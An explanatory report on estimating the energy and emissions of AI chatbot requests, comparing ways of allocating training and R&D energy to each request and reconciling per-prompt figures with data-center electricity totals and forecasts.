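The training-run method multiplies the energy of GPT-4o's run by ten, but the 10% share covers all the final runs in the period, including GPT-4.5's, which was much larger. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5's run is 40,000 H100s for 90 days. At the 1,050 watts per chip assumed for a GPT-4o query, that is about 90 gigawatt-hours, roughly twice the figure for GPT-4o's run. At $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's $5 billion would have paid for 2.5 billion chip-hours, or about 2,600 gigawatt-hours at the same wattage, compared with 430 to 540 under the training-run method.

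This estimate also divides the energy among too few uses. If each message took one second of chip time, a billion messages a day would take about 100 million chip-hours a year, or $0.2 billion at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI spent nine times as much on inference. Developers' requests, long reasoning, images and idle capacity account for some of the difference, and the average message may also use more than 0.3 Wh.

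Correcting only the first of these problems raises the result to about 7 Wh per message (2,600 gigawatt-hours divided by 365 billion messages). If ordinary chat then accounts for only a ninth of the R&D, in line with its share of inference spending, the result falls to 0.8 Wh. This matches the spending method's result because that method makes both corrections at once.

The spending method is therefore more consistent, and it also treats different users more sensibly. Dividing by the number of messages gives a one-line question the same share of R&D energy as a coding agent's request with 150,000 tokens of context. Scaling by spending gives the larger request a larger share. Anthropic's ratio of at least 1.5 would add 225 Wh or more for R&D to Hausfather's average Claude Code prompt, which uses about 150 Wh.

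But dollars aren't watt-hours. An H100 that draws 1,050 watts uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 4% of a $2 rental price. Most of the rest pays for the hardware, the building and the owner's profit. Several things can change the price without changing the electricity:

- **Contract length.** Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $5 billion was for short-term capacity that cost significantly more than similar capacity under multiyear contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, $5 billion of them would use only as much electricity as $2.5 billion of the others.
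- **Chip type.** An old chip is cheap to rent but uses more energy per token. A company that does research on its newest chips and serves customers on its oldest spends more dollars per watt-hour on research.
- **Idle time.** A reserved chip that does nothing costs the same as a busy one and draws a fraction of the power.

Spending can also change too fast for an old ratio to remain useful. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending for all of 2023 at $433 million, less than a twentieth of what it spent in that one quarter of 2026. A ratio of energy uses would be better than a ratio of spending. Anthropic has proposed something close to this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says the public should be able to track, among other things, how a company allocates its compute.

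### Epoch AI's 0.6 watt-hours

In a July 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky put the energy used for a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message at about 0.6 Wh. This is twice Epoch AI's earlier figure for a typical ChatGPT query, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase doesn't mean that chatbots became less efficient.

The overview doesn't show its calculation, but its total most likely combines the energy for the answer itself with a share of the energy for development, and more than one split is possible. If the answer uses 0.3 Wh, development adds another 0.3 Wh, which is more than GPT-4o's final training run alone would add and much less than all of OpenAI's R&D would. If development instead follows OpenAI's 2024 spending ratio of 2.8 to 1, the answer uses 0.16 Wh and development 0.44 Wh. An answer of 0.16 Wh is plausible for a free chatbot,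 because Epoch AI's original method gives 0.15 Wh for an answer of average length. The match may be a coincidence, since both numbers are rough.

| What a 0.3 Wh answer carries | Added energy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No development | 0 | 0.3 Wh |
| GPT-4o's final run | 0.16–0.20 Wh | About 0.5 Wh |
| All R&D, scaled by spending | 0.83 Wh | 1.1 Wh |
| All R&D, at ten times GPT-4o's final run | 1.6–2 Wh | 1.9–2.3 Wh |

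Ostrovsky's figure is useful as a sign that Epoch AI now thinks general readers should see a total that includes development. But adapting it to another model requires knowing which R&D it includes and how many requests that energy is divided among.

### BLOOM, counted from the factory

Few developers have published an account of a model's whole life. The best-known early one covers BLOOM, the open model that used about 4 Wh per request in its lightly used test deployment. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues divided the emissions from its final training run into three parts:

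| Source | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active computing | 24.7 tonnes | 49% |
| Idle equipment | 14.6 tonnes | 29% |
| Manufacture of the servers and GPUs | 11.2 tonnes | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 tonnes | |

Counting only active computing would have captured less than half of the total. The idle part is large because the machines draw power throughout a months-long run, even when they aren't calculating.

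The manufacturing share is high partly because BLOOM trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Epoch AI notes that French electricity is 5 to 10 times less carbon-intensive than that of most countries. With the same hardware and computing on a grid seven times as carbon-intensive, electricity would have caused about 275 tonnes of emissions, and manufacturing would have accounted for only 4% of the total.

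At the 57 grams per kilowatt-hour that the study used, 24.7 tonnes corresponds to 433 megawatt-hours, about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4o. But the model had few users. If the test deployment had continued for a year at the 558 requests an hour it received, the active computing for training would have come to 89 Wh per request, over 20 times the energy used to answer one.

The final run also used only about 37% of the electricity for the project's computing jobs. Smaller models, tests and evaluations used the rest. A newer study, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, applies this wider accounting to Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the research lab Kyutai. It tracks the GPU time spent on early experiments, failed training runs, debugging and ablations (tests that remove one component to see what it contributes). Developers can therefore keep such records, at least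 for small models.

### Mistral's life-cycle study

The French company Mistral did the most complete study of a commercial model, with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency. Two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives two sets of figures:

| | Mistral Large 2, to January 2025 | One 400-token reply from its assistant |
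|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 281,000 cubic meters | 45 milliliters |
| Resource depletion (in equivalent antimony, a scarce metal) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

Mistral labels the large figures as the footprint of training but describes them as the model's impact "after 18 months of usage". The 18 months can't refer to use of Large 2 alone, because Mistral released that model in July 2024, six months before January 2025. In Mistral's breakdown, training and inference together caused 85.5% of the greenhouse gas emissions, which suggests that the total includes some use.

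If the 20,400 tonnes all came from development, they would equal the emissions from about 18 billion replies. An assistant that wrote 10 million replies a day would take almost five years to write that many, longer than most models stay in service. Replies would account for a larger share of emissions if the assistant had more users, or if much of the 20,400 tonnes came from use. Mistral AI proposes that developers publish the impact of training and of a reply, but it treats the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle as optional. Readers need that ratio, or the number of replies, to work out how much of the training impact to assign to each reply.

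Mistral's 1.14 grams per reply is about 12 times Google's location-based figure for a median Gemini prompt, roughly 0.09 grams. Mistral's replies may be longer, its model may be larger, and its machines may be less busy. The two figures also count different things, and because Mistral didn't publish the energy in watt-hours, nobody can tell how much each difference contributes. Mistral calls its figure a "marginal" impact, but it includes a share of the emissions from making the servers, so it is closer to an average.

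The break-even points for water and resources differ from the one for carbon. Development used as much water as about 6 billion replies and depleted as many resources as about 4 billion. The share of a model's footprint that comes from training therefore depends on which impact is measured, even for the same model in the same study. The break-even points may differ because Mistral trained and served the model in places with different electricity and cooling.

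### Making the chips

Manufacturing estimates are the least certain part of these studies. Carbone 4 found that GPUs, processors and data-center buildings accounted for a significant share of Mistral's footprint, but that little data is available to measure it. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making its GPUs because nobody had published a reliable inventory of what goes into one.

Making AI chips probably uses little energy compared with running them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, used 24 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If all of it had gone into making 4 million GPUs, each would have taken 6,000 kilowatt-hours, which a GPU drawing 1 kilowatt uses in about eight months. Data centers keep GPUs for years. Spread over four years of constant use, the manufacturing energy would add about 0.05 Wh to an answer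 that takes one second of chip time. The actual amount for TSMC is much lower because it mostly makes other chips. Producing the servers, the raw materials and other companies' memory chips would add some energy.

Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of carbon emissions when the electricity is clean. Google's figures for the median Gemini prompt imply about 0.01 grams of emissions from making the hardware, which is about 30% of the total by Google's market-based accounting and 11% by the location-based method.

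### What reporting rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers give the documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt.

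The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, it covers only the amount of computation measured in a benchmark. Regulators can therefore compare the energy used in training runs, but the form doesn't include the number of requests or a rule for dividing the training energy among them.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a rule for software in general, the Software Carbon Intensity specification:

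carbon intensity = (energy × emissions per unit of energy + hardware emissions) ÷ number of functional units

A functional unit can be a request, a user or anything else that grows with use. The hardware emissions cover a share of manufacturing, based on how long and how fully the software uses the machines. The foundation's version for AI gives separate scores to the provider that builds a model and the consumer that runs it. Training counts toward the provider's score, so a company comparing two chatbots by their consumer scores won't see how much energy their developers used for research.

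The accounting standard that companies use for Scope 3 emissions counts all emissions from purchased goods and services up to the point of sale, including those from making the product. So in principle, a business that buys AI services should report a share of the emissions from developing them, even though its own prompts didn't cause the training. Suppliers would have to choose how to divide the energy used in development. Mistral AI's study followed the related standard for products. The company recommends that future studies use location-based emissions and include hardware manufacture, cooling and processors as well as GPU electricity.

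## Comparing per-request figures with total electricity use

A typical chatbot answer uses about 0.3 Wh, and the world's AI data centers drew almost 18 gigawatts on average in 2025. Multiplying the per-answer figure by the number of answers gives only a few percent of that total. A small part of the gap arises because the figure for a typical answer is the wrong one to multiply, but most of it is electricity used for things unrelated to chat messages.

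### From one request to a billion

Oviedo and colleagues put the median request at 0.31 Wh, so a billion requests a day might seem to need 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Their own total is 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per request. Two things account for the difference:

- **The fleet factor.** Dividing 0.73 Wh by 1.31, their allowance for uneven demand, networking and spare machines, leaves 0.56 Wh. This is the mean energy of a request.
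- **The gap between mean and median.** The mean of 0.56 Wh is 1.8 times the median.

Oviedo and colleagues drew answer lengths from an exponential distribution, in which short answers are the most common and a few are very long. The mean of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. The rest of the 1.8 ratio probably comes from pooling three models that use different amounts of energy and from random variation in server power and PUE. The gap could be wider or narrower in real traffic.

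The correct way to scale up is:

total energy = number of requests × mean energy per request × fleet factor

### One long request in ten

The mean also rises sharply when more of the requests are long. In a second scenario, Oviedo and colleagues assumed that 10% of the billion requests were long, with a median of 5,000 output tokens. The daily total rose from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. The 900 million ordinary requests still used about 0.66 GWh, so the 100 million long ones used 1.04 GWh, about 60% of the total, or about 10 Wh each.

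Nearly all the long requests use more electricity than the ordinary ones, so adding them would raise the median, but only from 0.31 to about 0.36 Wh. A company that published only its median would report an increase of about a sixth while its electricity use more than doubled.

Oviedo and colleagues assumed the 10% share so that long requests would account for about half of all tokens, as they do in records from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Consumer chat may include fewer long requests. The researchers expect better models, software and chips to offset much of the increase. With efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times, the mixed scenario uses 0.8 GWh a day, about as much as a billion ordinary requests use without the gains.

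The table applies these results to 10 billion requests a day, roughly the number of web searches people make. It also includes the round figure of 1 Wh that the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) uses as a generous average.

| Assumption | Energy per request | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median multiplied by the count | 0.31 Wh | 1.1 TWh |
| All ordinary, with efficiency gains | 0.33 Wh | 1.2 TWh |
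| All ordinary | 0.73 Wh | 2.7 TWh |
| 10% long, with efficiency gains | 0.8 Wh | 2.9 TWh |
| IEA's round figure | 1 Wh | 3.7 TWh |
| 10% long | 1.7 Wh | 6.2 TWh |

Oviedo and colleagues write that 10 billion requests a day would use around 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That matches only the row with efficiency gains and no long requests. Their baseline gives more than twice as much, and the baseline with long requests gives five times as much, 6.2 TWh. Even that is only 4% of what AI data centers used in 2025.

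### ChatGPT from the bottom up

The same multiplication works for a single product. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and Altman had just put the average query at 0.34 Wh:

- 2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 megawatt-hours a day
- 850 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 35 megawatts

The prompt count is well supported. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, Axios reported it in July 2025 and OpenAI confirmed it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, counted 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. That count covers only consumer plans, so it excludes the versions of ChatGPT that businesses and universities buy.

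The energy figure is less certain, but it dates from the same summer. If Altman's "average" is really a median and ChatGPT's traffic is as uneven as in the Microsoft simulation, the result rises to 64 megawatts. If Altman's figure also leaves out everything the fleet factor covers, the result is 83 megawatts. All three results are in the tens of megawatts, the power draw of one modest data center.

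### OpenAI from the top down

The other approach starts from the world total and works down to OpenAI's share of it.

AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to an IEA figure cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of 17.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it used the same share of the electricity, OpenAI drew 1.8 to 2.7 gigawatts, or 50 to 75 times the 35 megawatts from the bottom-up sum.

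Each input to this calculation has problems:

- **The world total is an estimate.** The IEA puts all data centers at 485 TWh in 2025, while S&P Global's figure is about 60% higher. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes, and notes that neither organization explains its method in detail. The line between AI-focused and other data centers is also blurred, because ordinary data centers contain some AI chips.
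- **OpenAI's share is uncertain.** Epoch AI divides about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning computing power equal to that many H100 chips, by a world total of 12 to 16 million. The range depends on how long new chips take to go into service after their sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% confidence range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI alone.
- **A share of compute is only a rough guide to a share of power.** Newer chips perform more calculations per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's data centers needed about 1,550 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2024 and 1,090 a year later. A company with newer chips than average uses a smaller share of the world's AI electricity than of its compute.
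- **The dates don't match.** The prompt count is from June and July, the electricity total is an average for the whole year, and the compute share is from December. OpenAI's share was smaller a year earlier.

OpenAI's own capacity figures avoid several of these problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave year-end figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, it was about 1.1 gigawatts in the middle of the year. That is 30 times the bottom-up figure rather than 50 to 75 times, so the mismatched dates probably account for about half of the original gap.

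The 1.1 gigawatts is a better figure for comparison, but it is the power the machines could draw, and they seldom draw that much. On the other hand, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI counted only the computing equipment, so cooling and power losses would add to the total. The figure also appears to exclude the servers on which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that these servers would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's compute.

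### What fills the gap

**R&D compute** is the largest item that anyone has estimated. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. R&D therefore uses about half of the 1.1 gigawatts, leaving about 0.53 gigawatts for running finished models, which is still 15 times the bottom-up figure.

OpenAI's spending gives nearly the same ratio. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, so with an even split, inference would have cost about $8 billion. At one second of chip time per message and $2 per chip-hour, the same assumptions as for 2024, 2.5 billion messages a day would cost $0.5 billion a year, a sixteenth of the inference spending. This check uses spending instead of power, but it shares some assumptions with the power-based check, including the even split.

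Idle capacity probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. The illustrative server in the section on idle machines is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but draws 7 at full load and 3 at 20% load. If OpenAI's inference servers behaved the same way, 0.53 gigawatts of capacity would draw between 0.16 and 0.37 gigawatts. The gap would then be a factor of about 4 to 10.

Overhead could narrow the gap further. If Altman's figure covers only the accelerators, applying Google's ratios of 1.7 and 2.4 would raise the total calculated from per-request figures to between 60 and 85 megawatts.

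**Programming interfaces and agents** add requests that the count of ChatGPT messages leaves out, because companies build their own products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI hasn't published how much energy these requests use. The IEA estimates that an agent making four to six calls to a reasoning model uses about 50 Wh on the GPUs alone, compared with 1.1 Wh for an agent without extended reasoning. At 50 Wh each, 48 million tasks a day, or about one for every 50 ChatGPT messages, would draw an average of 100 megawatts. The estimate comes from a benchmark that runs one request at a time. A busy service would use less energy per task, so it would need more tasks to reach the same total.

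Energy use is harder to estimate for **images and video**. According to the IEA, a high-resolution image may use ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much. If one prompt in a thousand produced a video that used 1,000 times as much energy as a text answer, those videos would use about as much electricity as all the text answers. Nobody outside the company knows what proportion of prompts produce videos.

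These items are large enough to fill the gap, but no one can say how much each contributes.

### The rest of the world's AI

The same gap appears in global figures. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie starts from the IEA's 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, which come to about 2% of the 155 TWh, and asks what used the other 98%.

Final training runs account for little of it. Training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the total. Experiments and unreleased models take much more, as they do at OpenAI. But many of the chips don't belong to chatbot developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, freely available models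 and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI chips were used for those social media systems.

Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the missing electricity is this scattered use, which includes AI summaries in search results, advertising, content moderation and translation. Epoch AI's shares support this explanation for much of the missing electricity. If the five developers used under half of the 155 TWh, and half of their share went to R&D, their products together used less than about 39 TWh. Ten billion chatbot queries a day at 1 Wh each would use about a tenth of that over a year. The rest would have to come from agents, images, video, business use and idle machines.

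### Charging everything to the chats

One way to account for the gap in OpenAI's figures is to divide all of its estimated electricity use by the number of ChatGPT prompts. At 1.8 to 2.7 gigawatts, that gives 17 to 25 Wh per prompt, or 50 to 75 times Altman's figure.

OpenAI's total electricity use divided by the number of ChatGPT prompts is best read as an upper bound on the average energy per text answer, because the total also includes research, other companies' requests, images and idle machines. The figure would rise if OpenAI rented more chips to develop a video model, even if no answer used more energy, and it would fall if more people used ChatGPT on the same machines.

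The bound is only as reliable as its inputs. Using the 1.1 gigawatts for mid-2025 lowers it to about 10 Wh, while including cooling and Microsoft's servers would raise it. The bound applies to the average request, so a single long request can use more.

A better estimate would count only the electricity that serves chat, plus whatever share of R&D the chosen rule assigns to it.

### What each side concludes

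Some people conclude from the gap that small per-prompt figures mislead the public. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* makes a mild version of this argument. It says that the data on chatbot queries is now fairly good, but that these queries account for a shrinking share of AI's demand. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. In mid-2025, an estimate of OpenAI's electricity use based only on its chat prompts would have been about 30 times too low.

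Others conclude that the total is a poor guide to the electricity one person's chats use. Twenty messages a day at 0.34 Wh each use about 7 Wh. Average electricity use in the European Union, including industry, is about 17,000 Wh per person per day, according to Our World in Data, so the messages add 0.04%. Even at 25 Wh each, the highest figure per prompt, they would add 3%. Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use, including a share of the electricity used to develop the model.

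Both conclusions are correct, but one concerns a person and the other an industry, so neither settles the other question. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that 10 billion text requests a day would be a manageable load, and they attribute the greatest strain on grids to training, rapid adoption and the concentration of new data centers. Their calculation can't show that AI inference as a whole is a small load, because it leaves out images, video and the tools that agents run.

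The reassurance that an individual's AI use is small also depends on what they use it for. Ritchie considers someone who gives an agent 24 demanding tasks a day at 100 Wh each, doubling the IEA's 50 Wh to cover equipment other than the GPUs. That comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 7% of the average American's daily electricity use. A million people working this way would use 100 megawatts on average, nearly three times the bottom-up figure for all of ChatGPT's consumer messages in mid-2025.

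### What forecasters should use instead

A forecast based on requests would need the number of requests of every kind, the mean energy of each kind and the likely change in both. Companies don't publish these numbers. The IEA instead starts from the servers that manufacturers ship:

electricity = power rating of installed servers × average share of that rating in use × PUE × hours

Total electricity use includes every use of the machines, even undisclosed ones. In the IEA's central forecast, annual accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when the world adds about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year. In 2030, AI-focused data centers use about 465 TWh, three times as much as in 2025, and all data centers use about 950 TWh.

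The weakest input is the average share of their rated power that servers draw. With a PUE of 1.145, 20 gigawatts of new servers would use about 120 TWh a year at 60% of their rated power and 60 TWh at 30%. Operators could measure this share and publish it without revealing anything about their models.

Forecasters can check shipments against supply limits. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough high-speed memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take about five. These delays are the main reason the IEA hasn't raised its forecast for 2030 despite the surge in investment.

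Extrapolating recent growth gives a much higher result. Ostrovsky writes that if current trends continue, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA's 465 TWh for the whole world equals an average draw of 53 gigawatts. The 100 gigawatts is capacity rather than average draw, but even at 60% of capacity, the United States alone would exceed the IEA's world figure. Which forecast is closer depends mostly on how long the supply limits last.

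Older forecasts are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating electricity use. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of the US grid's electricity by 2010, but the actual share was about 2%. A 2015 projection had data centers using 8,000 TWh by 2030, more than eight times the IEA's current figure for that year.

Lists of planned data centers also require caution. In Texas, requests to connect large new loads to the grid grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. About three quarters of the requests were for data centers when the count began. Many of these projects will never be built, so projects under construction are a much safer basis for a forecast than applications.

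Grid operators also need to know where the load will be. Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but more than a fifth of Ireland's and over a quarter of Virginia's. A finished site can take years to reach its planned load, because developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and install servers gradually.
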